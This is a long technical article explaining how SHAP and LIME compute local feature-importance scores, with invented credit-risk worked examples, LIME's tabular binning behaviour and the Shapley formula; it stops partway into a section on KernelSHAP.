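# SHAP and LIME: how their feature importance scores are made, why they differ and how to check them

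## What a local importance score says about a prediction

SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model, such as a bank's estimate that an applicant will default. Each method gives every input feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to the prediction. In their general form, both methods change the inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings. They define "contributed" differently, so their scores don't measure the same quantity, although analysts often print them side by side as if they did.

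The idea behind SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls a central solution concept of the field. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the rule to single predictions, treating the feature values as the team and the change in the prediction as the earnings. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) extended the method to any classification or regression model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one near the case being explained. Lundberg and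 Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley's numbers with a particular choice of weights, and named the result SHAP.

SHAP and LIME are both still widely used in 2026, SHAP more so. Shiddik (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed 70 healthcare studies published between 2017 and 2025 and found that SHAP and LIME were the most common methods, appearing in 38 and 21 studies. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of research on diet, exercise and similar topics, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method chose SHAP and one chose LIME. This popularity is weak evidence that the methods are suitable, because *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for heart specialists, attributes the repeated use of the same few methods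 to their popularity rather than to systematic comparison.

### One prediction and its scores

A model here is a function that takes a row of feature values, x, and returns a number, f(x). In classification, the number is usually the probability of one class. The instance is the row whose prediction someone wants to explain.

Take a credit model that estimates the risk of default (all figures here are invented). Averaged over past applicants, its output is 20%. For one applicant it returns 34%, and an explanation method supplies the right-hand column:

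| Feature | This applicant | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | 2 | +11 |
| Existing debts | €12,000 | +6 |
| Yearly income | €28,000 | +2 |
| Years as a customer | 9 | −5 |
| Sum | | +14 |

That column is a local feature attribution. Its entries add up to 14 points, the gap between 20% and 34%. Lundberg and Lee use the term "additive feature attribution" for any method that approximates the prediction f(x) with a sum φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is a starting value and each of the m features has one term. The sum always equals the prediction with exact SHAP values, but not necessarily with LIME.

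The +11 means roughly that, under the method's own rule for sharing credit, this applicant's two missed payments account for 11 of the 14 points separating the prediction from the average. The other features contribute a net 3 points. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against reading the score as the change one would see after retraining the model without the missed-payments column. It also warns that a positive score doesn't mean a higher feature value would raise the prediction further. To find that out, one has to vary the feature and plot the model's predictions.

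The scores are local, so they apply only to this applicant, whereas a global score describes the whole model. Local scores are useful because complex models are hard to summarise. Lundberg and Lee (2016) point out in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that a linear model has one list of coefficients that holds for every row, while a complex model has nothing so compact but is easier to describe on a single row. However, local findings don't generalise to other applicants or to the model as a whole. A past bankruptcy may decide the prediction for the one applicant in two hundred who has one, and barely affect an average over all applicants. Income may matter a great deal to the model overall and contribute nothing for an applicant whose income is typical.

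Global scores also measure different things. One common method averages the absolute values of the local SHAP scores over many rows, so the result is still in units of the prediction. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) reserves the word "importance" for influence on predictive performance, which is what permutation importance measures. The two methods can disagree badly about a column. If a model has fitted noise in a column, that column changes the predictions and gets large SHAP scores, but shuffling it on fresh data doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

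### Used by the model, predictive in the data, or a cause

Suppose missed payments top the list. In practice, a model can rely on missed payments even if they don't predict default among real borrowers, and they can predict default without causing it. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that missed payments predict or cause default.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, separated the first two with a small experiment. Using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, which is right in that the model never receives it. Another version, which fills in features it treats as unknown differently, gave body mass index some of the credit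 and the other features less. That is also right in a different sense, because body mass index carries information about waist circumference and the other features, and so about what the model will predict.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about this bank's model, so a feature outside the model doesn't help. A cancer biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug doesn't care about one particular model, since many others would fit the data equally well, and would rather see credit spread over every informative gene. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explanation resemble the loan case. But they also note that scores for features the model isn't given can reveal that it is reconstructing a sensitive attribute, which its builders deliberately removed, from the remaining columns.

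Local importance scores are an even poorer guide to causation. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They then trained a model to predict who would renew and computed SHAP scores for it. Customers who reported more bugs got higher scores for renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one makes it slightly less likely. This happened because the training data didn't include how much each customer needs the product. People who need it use it heavily, hit more bugs, bother to report them, and renew. Discounts slightly increase renewal but got negative scores, because sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who were already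 lukewarm.

Recording every relevant variable does not fix this problem. In the simulation, the data included everything that influenced renewal. Advertising spend had no effect on renewal but still received positive scores, because it tracked monthly usage and recent upgrades so closely that the model used it as a summary of both. SHAP described the model correctly in all three cases, but a manager who raised the advertising budget because of the scores would have wasted the money. The same caution applies to global scores, and *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for computing them, states that importance does not imply a causal effect.

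Local scores can still help find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model trained on this dataset would look accurate in validation but fail on new patients. An ID number doesn't cause disease, so seeing "patient ID" near the top of a list of local scores makes the flaw easy to spot, which it would not be from the predictions alone.

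### Why "importance" needs a definition

In a model that only adds up weighted features, a natural measure of a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If each missed payment adds 4 points of risk and the average applicant has missed half a payment, then two missed payments contribute 4 × (2 − 0.5) = 6 points.

When a model multiplies features, the scores found by removing each feature in turn don't add up to the prediction. In its simplest form, a lender's expected loss is the probability of default times the amount lent, so a 10% probability and a €20,000 loan give an expected loss of €2,000. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole €2,000. Scoring by removal therefore credits each factor with €2,000, for a total of €4,000, twice the expected loss.

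Zero is an odd point of comparison, so take an average applicant instead, with a probability of 4% and a loan of €10,000. The expected loss there is €400, which leaves €1,600 to explain. Changing only the probability to 10% gives €1,000. Changing only the amount to €20,000 gives €800. From these four outputs one can compute at least five sets of scores:

| Rule | Probability | Amount | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
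| Start from this applicant, reset one factor to average | €1,200 | €1,000 | €2,200 |
| Start from the average applicant, change one factor | €600 | €400 | €1,000 |
| Change the probability first, then the amount | €600 | €1,000 | €1,600 |
| Change the amount first, then the probability | €1,200 | €400 | €1,600 |
| Average the two orders | €900 | €700 | €1,600 |

The arithmetic is correct under every rule. Of the €1,600, the higher probability would produce €600 by itself and the larger loan €400 by itself. The other €600 arises only because both are high at once, and the rules treat it differently. Resetting one factor at a time counts it twice, while changing one factor at a time leaves it out. A fixed order assigns it to whichever factor comes last. Shapley's rule, which SHAP adopts, averages the orders and so splits it equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal split on the ground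 that the joint effect would not exist without every feature involved in it, so each is equally responsible. That seems reasonable, but it is a convention about fairness that the facts about lending don't require.

The choice can also change the ranking. A published alternative called breakDown, which Molnar describes in *Shapley Values*, starts with the feature that would contribute most and adds the rest step by step. Here it would start with the probability but rank the amount first, €1,000 to €600, whereas Shapley's rule ranks the probability first, €900 to €700. Since the two methods can rank features differently even in a single multiplication, it isn't surprising when they disagree about a model with forty features.

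Removing inputs can also fail in the opposite way, by giving no input any importance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose value is 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the value at 1, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Their method compares the expected value across every subset of known inputs. With both hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected value is 3/4, and knowing either input raises it to 1. The method divides the difference of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

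### Something has to fill the gap

Each of these calculations removed a feature by replacing its value with another. Explanation methods have to do the same with real models because, as Lundberg and Lee observe, most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. For example, a credit model that expects four numbers can't run on three. An explanation method therefore has to define what "absent" means, and there are several possible definitions.

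One way to leave a feature out of a prediction is to retrain the model without it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in earlier work, but it requires a separate model for every subset of features, and the retrained models are not the one being explained. Another way is to blank the feature out, as LIME does when it sets a word's count to zero in a text or greys out a patch of an image. A third is to replace the feature's value with one from another row of the data. Molnar illustrates this with a model of apartment prices. To measure the effect of a ban on cats when the only other known features are the nearby park and the floor area, he keeps those three values and takes the floor level from another apartment drawn at random. The model predicts €310,000. He then also takes the cat policy from that apartment, which allows cats, and the prediction rises to €320,000. The ban therefore contributed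 −€10,000 on this draw. The figure varies from draw to draw, so the method averages over many.

A feature's importance score also depends on which data the replacement values come from. Molnar also explains a model that gave one penguin a 21% chance of being female. With the same model and the same penguin, body weight came out as the main reason for the low figure when the replacement values came only from penguins of its own species, but not when they came from all species together.

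Borrowing values from other rows is more of a problem when features are correlated, meaning that knowing one tells you something about another. For example, applicants with long careers tend to be older. Correlation strictly refers to straight-line relationships between pairs, but any dependence causes the same problem, including when several columns jointly predict another. Correlated features share information, so a model can often use either one and predict about equally well, as it did with advertising spend. They also restrict which combinations of values occur. Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, note that most SHAP implementations assume independent features and that this assumption rarely holds. If we treat a 19-year-old applicant's years of employment as absent and borrow values from random rows, the model will eventually receive a 19-year-old with thirty years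 in the same job. The training data contained nobody like that, but the model's prediction for this applicant still goes into the score.

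## How LIME computes its scores

LIME also needs a rule for what replaces an absent feature, and its rule for tables differs from the one in the paper that introduced the method. The overall procedure is the same in both cases. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model, called the surrogate model, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the instance. The surrogate model's coefficients are the scores.

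### Copies, weights and a linear fit

LIME first translates the instance into a simplified input, a list of ones and zeros in which 1 means that a feature keeps the instance's value and 0 means that it counts as absent. The instance itself is all ones. The simplified input can differ from the model's own input. For example, a text classifier may run on long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the simplified input only records which words are present. This translation limits what the scores can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that could not be explained by which image patches are present or absent.

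LIME then switches some of the ones to zero. It draws at random how many to keep and which ones, turns the result back into an input the model accepts (a text with some words missing, say), and records the model's output. Each copy gets a weight from an exponential kernel:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for a copy identical to the instance, 0.37 at a distance of one kernel width, and below 0.02 at two. A small width therefore restricts the fit to near-duplicates of the instance, while a large one gives distant copies almost full weight.

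The last step is to find the linear model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum is a weighted squared error over all copies, where f(z) is the complex model's output for a copy and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from the simplified input. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to K features by setting Ω(g) to zero if g uses at most K and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

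The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### What the library does with a table

A column such as income has no obvious "absent" value, so LIME's public Python library checks whether a copy's income falls in the same range as the applicant's. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the steps. The library cuts each numerical feature at the quartiles of the training data, giving four bins that each hold about a quarter of the rows. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each of these features and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve fitted to the bin's training values.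 The simplified input is 1 for each feature where the copy falls in the applicant's bin and 0 elsewhere. For a categorical feature, the library draws a category at its training frequency and enters 1 if it matches the applicant's.

Take the loan applicant from the previous section, with the number of missed payments as a categorical feature. Suppose the applicant's bins are €8,000 to €15,000 for debts, €24,000 to €35,000 for income and 5 to 11 for years as a customer. Three of the copies might look like this (again with invented figures):

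| | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Years | Simplified input | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2 | €12,000 | €28,000 | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 34% | 1.00 |
| Copy A | 2 | €9,400 | €61,000 | 7 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 29% | 0.80 |
| Copy B | 0 | €21,300 | €31,500 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 26% | 0.51 |
| Copy C | 0 | €1,200 | €40,000 | 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8% | 0.41 |

Copy A's debts are €2,600 lower than the applicant's, but they count as unchanged because both amounts fall in the same bin. The library also draws each feature independently, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, the copies don't preserve correlations in the training data.

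A sample's weight depends only on how many of its features fall in different bins from the applicant's. The applicant's income is €28,000, so an income of €24,100 counts as the same because it falls in the same bin. Incomes of €35,100 and €200,000 both count as different, and equally so. If k features fall in different bins, the weight is exp(−k / (2 × width²)). This is the square root of the kernel in the 2016 paper, so at a given width the weights fall more slowly as k increases.

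Published descriptions give different default widths. In the LIME library, both the current documentation and the source file, *lime tabular*, use 0.75√d for d features. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), which is about 15% larger. Their theorems hold for any width, so the slip doesn't affect them, but anyone reproducing a set of scores should use the library's value, which is 1.5 for the applicant's four features. With this default, a copy whose features have all left their original bins keeps a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features.

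The library makes 5,000 copies by default and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The default penalty of 1 has little effect. With 5,000 copies, Garreau and von Luxburg found the results indistinguishable from ordinary least squares, and they saw the scores shrink only when they raised the penalty to 1,000.

The documentation also shows that the library no longer selects features as the paper did. It reports ten features by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds features to the surrogate one at a time. For more than six, it fits the surrogate once on all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value. Along with the scores, it returns an R squared that measures how well the linear surrogate matches the complex model on the weighted copies. It also returns the surrogate's prediction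 for the instance, which the user can compare with the complex model's prediction.

Garreau and von Luxburg mention two R packages that handle binning differently. The localModel package chooses bins separately for each instance, and iml uses no bins. Writing only "we used LIME" in a report therefore leaves out much of what determines the scores.

### A contrast between bins

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they derived the formula. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty, assumes that the model's output is bounded, and covers instances within the range of the bins. When the kernel width is large, the score of a feature is

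p / (p − 1) × (mean output when the feature stays in the instance's bin − mean output over all copies)

where p is the number of bins. Suppose the credit model's output, averaged over copies, is 26% when income is in the lowest bin, then 22%, 18% and 14% in the bins above. The overall mean is 20%. Our applicant is in the second bin, so the score for income is 4/3 × (22 − 20), or about +2.7 points.

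The factor 4/3 corrects for the overall mean including the copies whose income stayed in the applicant's bin. The score therefore equals the mean output in the applicant's bin minus the mean output in the other three: 22 − (26 + 18 + 14)/3 = 2.7. In both means, the applicant's other features, including debts, missed payments and years as a customer, have also been replaced at random. The 34% prediction that the score is supposed to explain has almost no effect on it, since the applicant is one row among 5,000.

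At the default width, the weights do little to bring the calculation back to the applicant's neighbourhood. Each feature of a copy leaves its bin three times out of four, so in a table with ten columns a typical copy differs from the instance in seven or eight features. The chance that a copy stays in all ten bins is about one in a million. The weights raise the share of copies in which a given feature stays in its bin from 25% to only about 27% with ten columns, and to 29% with four. Garreau and von Luxburg say that using a width this large is equivalent to giving every copy a weight of 1.

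So the default score is hardly local, because it compares the instance's bin with the other bins across nearly the whole range of the data. It doesn't measure the model's slope at the instance or show what would happen if this applicant earned €1,000 more. It can still be useful. A score of +2.7 for "income between €24,000 and €35,000" correctly indicates that the model tends to give higher risks in that bracket than outside it when the other features vary at random.

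### What the bins do to the scores

A feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, because moving it between bins never changes the output. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any bounded model and confirmed it on a wine-quality model that didn't use six of its columns. The scores are also additive across models, so if a model is the average of many decision trees, its scores are the averages of the trees' scores.

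For a linear model, the score is the feature's coefficient times a gap: the mean value in the instance's bin minus the average of the other bins' means. The scores are thus proportional to the coefficients, which is what one would want. But the gap depends on where the bin edges fall. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a coefficient of 1:

| Feature value | Score with four bins | Score with five bins |
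|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.3 | 0 |
| 4.9 | +3.3 | +5 |
| 5.1 | +10 | +5 |
| 9 | +10 | +10 |

With four bins, moving from 4.9 to 5.1 triples the score, but moving from 5.1 to 9 doesn't change it. Two applicants in the same bins get the same scores even if the model gives them different predictions, so the scores and the surrogate's intercept cannot add up to both predictions. Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a bin edge can get quite different scores, as in the rows for −1 and 1. Reviewers who see different explanations for similar cases should check the bin edges before concluding that the model is erratic.

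The zeros in the five-bin column are more troubling because they appear whatever the coefficient is. The middle bin runs from −2 to 2 and has a mean of 0, as do the other four bins together, so the gap between the means is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features. When they changed from four bins to five, all ten scores became nearly zero for the same model and instance.

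The default of four bins avoids this in symmetric data but not always in skewed data. Suppose the mean incomes in the four quartiles are €15,000, €27,000, €42,000 and €84,000. The first, second and fourth average €42,000, the same as the mean of the third. If the model is linear, LIME would give any applicant in the third quartile a score of zero for income, however heavily the model relied on it. A zero from default LIME can therefore mean that the feature has no effect, or that the instance is in a bin whose average matches that of the other bins. Plotting the model's output against the feature distinguishes the two.

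Under LIME's default weights, kernel width matters less than many warnings suggest. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, whether linear or curved, the width drops out of the formula for the scores. The width matters when features interact, because a narrower width gives more weight to copies whose other features stayed near the instance's values, where the feature being scored may have a different effect. Changing the width can then even change a score's sign. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on wine data, running LIME 100 times with 1,000 copies each, the score of one of the first four features switched between negative and positive. All the scores shrank towards zero as the width approached zero, partly because the ridge penalty dominates once most copies have almost no weight.

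Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width to avoid such behaviour, and consider the default satisfactory. This is reasonable advice for getting steady scores, but a large width also makes the scores less local and will hide any reversal in a feature's effect near this applicant.

The width can distort the scores more if the weights use the actual distance between copy and instance instead of counting bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed such a version of LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose two features matter equally. At a width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second score became zero but the first did not. It also showed that the surrogate's prediction for the instance generally differs from the model's, even though the model is itself linear.

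Binning can also produce misleading scores for models with sharp rules, such as decision trees. A model might add 40 points of risk only when income is in the lowest quartile and debts are in the highest. An applicant with a low income and hardly any debt doesn't trigger the rule, and small changes to either number don't change the prediction. LIME nevertheless gives low income a score of about +10 at a large width, because a quarter of the copies that keep the low income have debts in the top quartile and trigger the rule. Debts get a score of about −3. Garreau and von Luxburg regard such scores as artifacts and expect them to be less visible with many features, since an instance then rarely matches a rule in most of its bins. The +10 is correct as a contrast between bins and misleads only readers who take it as a description of what the model does near this applicant.

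### Turning the bins off

Users can turn binning off in the library, which changes what the scores mean. According to the source file, the library then draws values for each numerical feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and fits the surrogate to standardised values. Each score is then a slope, the change in the surrogate's output when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

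The sign can flip as a result. In the income example, the model's output falls from 26% to 14% as income rises, so the slope is roughly −5 points per standard deviation. With bins, the same applicant's income scored +2.7. Both numbers are right, because more income lowers the risk but this applicant's bracket still carries more risk than the others. The label in the library's printout helps tell them apart, since binned scores come with a range ("24,000 < income ≤ 35,000") and slopes with only the feature's name. Some charts show a third quantity, the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, as in the penguin example in Molnar's chapter *LIME*.

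Even with the bins turned off, the slope isn't local because, as Molnar notes, the library centres its copies on the mean of the training data rather than on the instance. At the default width, the weights shift this centre only slightly towards the instance. *Explaining the Explainer* gives a formula for the shift. With ten features, it puts the centre of the weighted copies about 15% of the way from the data's mean to the instance. If an applicant's income is two standard deviations above the mean, the slope mostly describes people whose incomes are around 0.3 standard deviations above it.

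A separate option, `sample_around_instance`, centres the copies on the instance. It is off by default and, in the source file, has no effect while binning is on. Even with the option on and binning off, the default width leaves the copies spread over most of a standard deviation in each direction when there are ten features, so getting close to a local slope also requires a smaller width.

The kernel width sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the instance, and Molnar knows of no good way to find the best width. He calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME. In his example, the model has a single feature, its output is a curve, and the instance sits at 1.6. Three kernel widths produce three surrogate lines that disagree about whether the feature's effect there is positive, negative or absent, because each line is a fair summary of a different stretch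 of the curve. Molnar advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense, but an analyst who does this can easily stop at the width whose explanation looks most plausible. It is safer to fix the width in advance, based on how large a change in the feature one cares about, and to report the results at other widths as well.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text and images, so their results give little evidence about how well the quartile bins in the tabular version work. Their most direct test used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review, using 15,000 copies of each. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the model had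 used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method that repeatedly removed the most influential word did much worse on the decision trees, where changing one word at a time often has no effect.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the features that a sparse text model uses. However, the test measured recall, which counts only whether the right words are on the list, so a method that gave those words scores with the wrong size, order or sign would have done equally well. The test also required models simple enough for us to know which features they used, and people mostly use LIME on more complex models.

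Other experiments tested whether explanations help people judge a model. One used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on a new set of web pages about religion. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited online who weren't machine-learning experts were good at choosing the better classifier from explanations of six posts. They did best with LIME's explanations but also did well with those from the word-removal method, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

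In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

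Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The task was also easy, since the flaw was large, visible and familiar to anyone who had studied spurious correlations, and nearly half the students had suspected it before seeing an explanation. The students saw no explanations for a classifier that worked properly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often LIME would have led them to distrust a working model, or to accept one whose flaw was less obvious than a reliance on snow.

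## How SHAP computes its scores

SHAP also runs the model on altered copies of the instance, but it starts from a definition of the scores instead of a fitting procedure. The definition uses the model's output for every coalition. A coalition is a subset of features that keep the instance's values while the others count as absent. The value function, v, gives the output for each coalition, and Shapley's formula combines these outputs into one score per feature.

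### Filling in absent features

The SHAP library usually fills absent features from background data, a set of rows that the user supplies, often a sample of the training data. For each coalition, it makes one copy of the instance per background row, gives the absent features that row's values, and averages the model's outputs over the copies.

The expected-loss model from the first section multiplies the probability of default by the amount lent, and is small enough to work through by hand. The borrower has a probability of 10% and a loan of €20,000. Suppose the background data consist of two past borrowers, one with a probability of 2% and a loan of €5,000, and the other with a probability of 6% and a loan of €15,000.

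| Known features | Copies the model sees | Average output, v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% × €5,000 and 6% × €15,000 | €500 |
| Probability | 10% × €5,000 and 10% × €15,000 | €1,000 |
| Amount | 2% × €20,000 and 6% × €20,000 | €800 |
| Both | 10% × €20,000 | €2,000 |

The probability adds €500 if it comes first and €1,200 if the amount is already known, so its score is the average, €850. The amount adds €300 if it comes first and €1,000 if the probability is already known, so its score is €650. The two scores sum to €1,500, which is the prediction of €2,000 minus the base value of €500. The base value is the model's mean prediction over the background data, when neither feature is known.

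The same calculation gave €900 and €700 in the first section, where the only reference was an average borrower with 4% and €10,000. The two background rows have the same averages, but the scores differ because the mean of the predictions (€500) is not the prediction for the mean row (€400). SHAP's documentation suggests that users with larger problems replace the background data with a single reference value or a summary made by clustering. This saves time but can shift every score.

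The number of background rows also affects the scores. SHAP's standard tool for masking tables keeps at most 100 rows by default and samples from anything larger, so an analyst who passes in 50,000 rows gets scores relative to 100 of them. If predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean for 100 random rows will typically differ from the mean for all the rows by about 1.5 points. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message about this sampling since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, but at a level that Python hides by default.

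Within each copy, all the absent features come from the same background row, so they keep their relationships with one another but not with the features that are present. shapiq, a newer Python library for Shapley values, does the same by default but can also draw each absent feature separately. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead fills the absent features with values that fit the present ones (conditional SHAP). Under that definition, draws that ignore the present features (marginal SHAP) are an approximation that assumes the features are independent. The calculations here use marginal SHAP unless otherwise noted.

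### Averaging over every order

For a model with m features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction multiplying this difference is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The score is therefore the average amount that feature i adds, taken over every order.

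Suppose a credit model uses three features and gives these average outputs (invented, in percent):

| None | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Missed payments, debts | Missed payments, income | Debts, income | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 23 | 21 | 37 | 30 | 26 | 41 |

Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Missed payments adds | Debts adds | Income adds |
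|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debts, income | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Missed payments, income, debts | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Debts, missed payments, income | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Debts, income, missed payments | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Income, missed payments, debts | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Income, debts, missed payments | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 11.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

Every row adds up to 21 points, the difference between 20% and 41%, so the averages do too. A single score doesn't show how much the values in its column vary. Missed payments add 8 points when nothing else is known and 15 when everything else is known, and their average of 11.5 doesn't equal the number of points they add in any of the six orders.

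### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Lundberg and Lee justify this averaging with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value plus all the scores equals the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance itself gets a score of zero. This applies to a word that doesn't occur in a text, for example. In a complete table every feature is present, so the property rules nothing out.
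- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its score doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties. As printed, it also needs symmetry, the condition that two features that add the same amount to every coalition must get the same score. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual game-theoretic list of properties, which includes symmetry. Lundberg and Lee regard symmetry as redundant, but without it, a rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also satisfies the three properties. For example, adding missed payments, then debts, then income gives different scores of 8, 9 and 4.

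For a reviewer, a more important condition is that the theorem holds only for a given value function. The properties take the coalition outputs as given and don't determine how to fill in an absent feature. In the lending example, scores of €900 and €700 satisfy every property with one choice of background data, and so do €850 and €650 with another. Chen and colleagues' two versions of SHAP also satisfy every property, though they disagreed about body mass index. Citing the theorem justifies the averaging, but an analyst still has to justify the choice of background data and the rule for filling in absent features.

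Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide credit in two simple cases, one with 30 respondents and one with 52. In one case, three men earn $5 between them because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The others answered four and none. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the averaging matches intuitions about fairness. It doesn't support any particular way of filling in absent features, because a man who takes no part in this example scores nothing.

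### The formula for linear models

Linear models need no averaging over orders. Let the model be f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ, and let x̄ᵢ be the mean of feature i in the background data. While feature i is absent, it contributes wᵢx̄ᵢ to the average output. Once it is present, it contributes wᵢxᵢ, whatever else the coalition contains. So it adds the same amount in every order, which is the measure the first section used for such models:

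φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

The derivation only requires that the way absent features are filled in doesn't depend on the values of the present ones, so the features don't have to be independent. When every feature is absent, the result is the base value, b + w₁x̄₁ + … + wₘx̄ₘ, which is the mean prediction.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper gives the intercept b as the base value instead of the mean prediction. In the first section's example, each missed payment adds 4 points and the average number of missed payments is 0.5. If the model also has an intercept of 10% and adds half a point per €1,000 of debt, and the mean debt is €8,000, the mean prediction is 16%. An applicant with two missed payments and €12,000 of debt gets a prediction of 24% and scores of +6 and +2. Adding these scores to the mean prediction gives 24%, but adding them to the intercept gives 18%, which violates local accuracy. The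 paper's base value is correct only when the coefficients times the means add up to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero.

### Estimating the scores by sampling

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to about a million for twenty. For each coalition, the model has to run once per background row. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. By default, the R package kernelshap calculates exact scores for up to eight features and relies partly on sampling when there are more.

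The simplest way to estimate the scores is to sample feature orders at random. For each order, the algorithm starts with all features absent, switches them to the instance's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages each feature's changes over many orders. In the three-feature example, the change from missed payments has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across orders, so an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.3 points. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

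KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to lists of ones and zeros, but it weights each coalition by

weight = (m − 1) / [ C(m, s) × s × (m − s) ]

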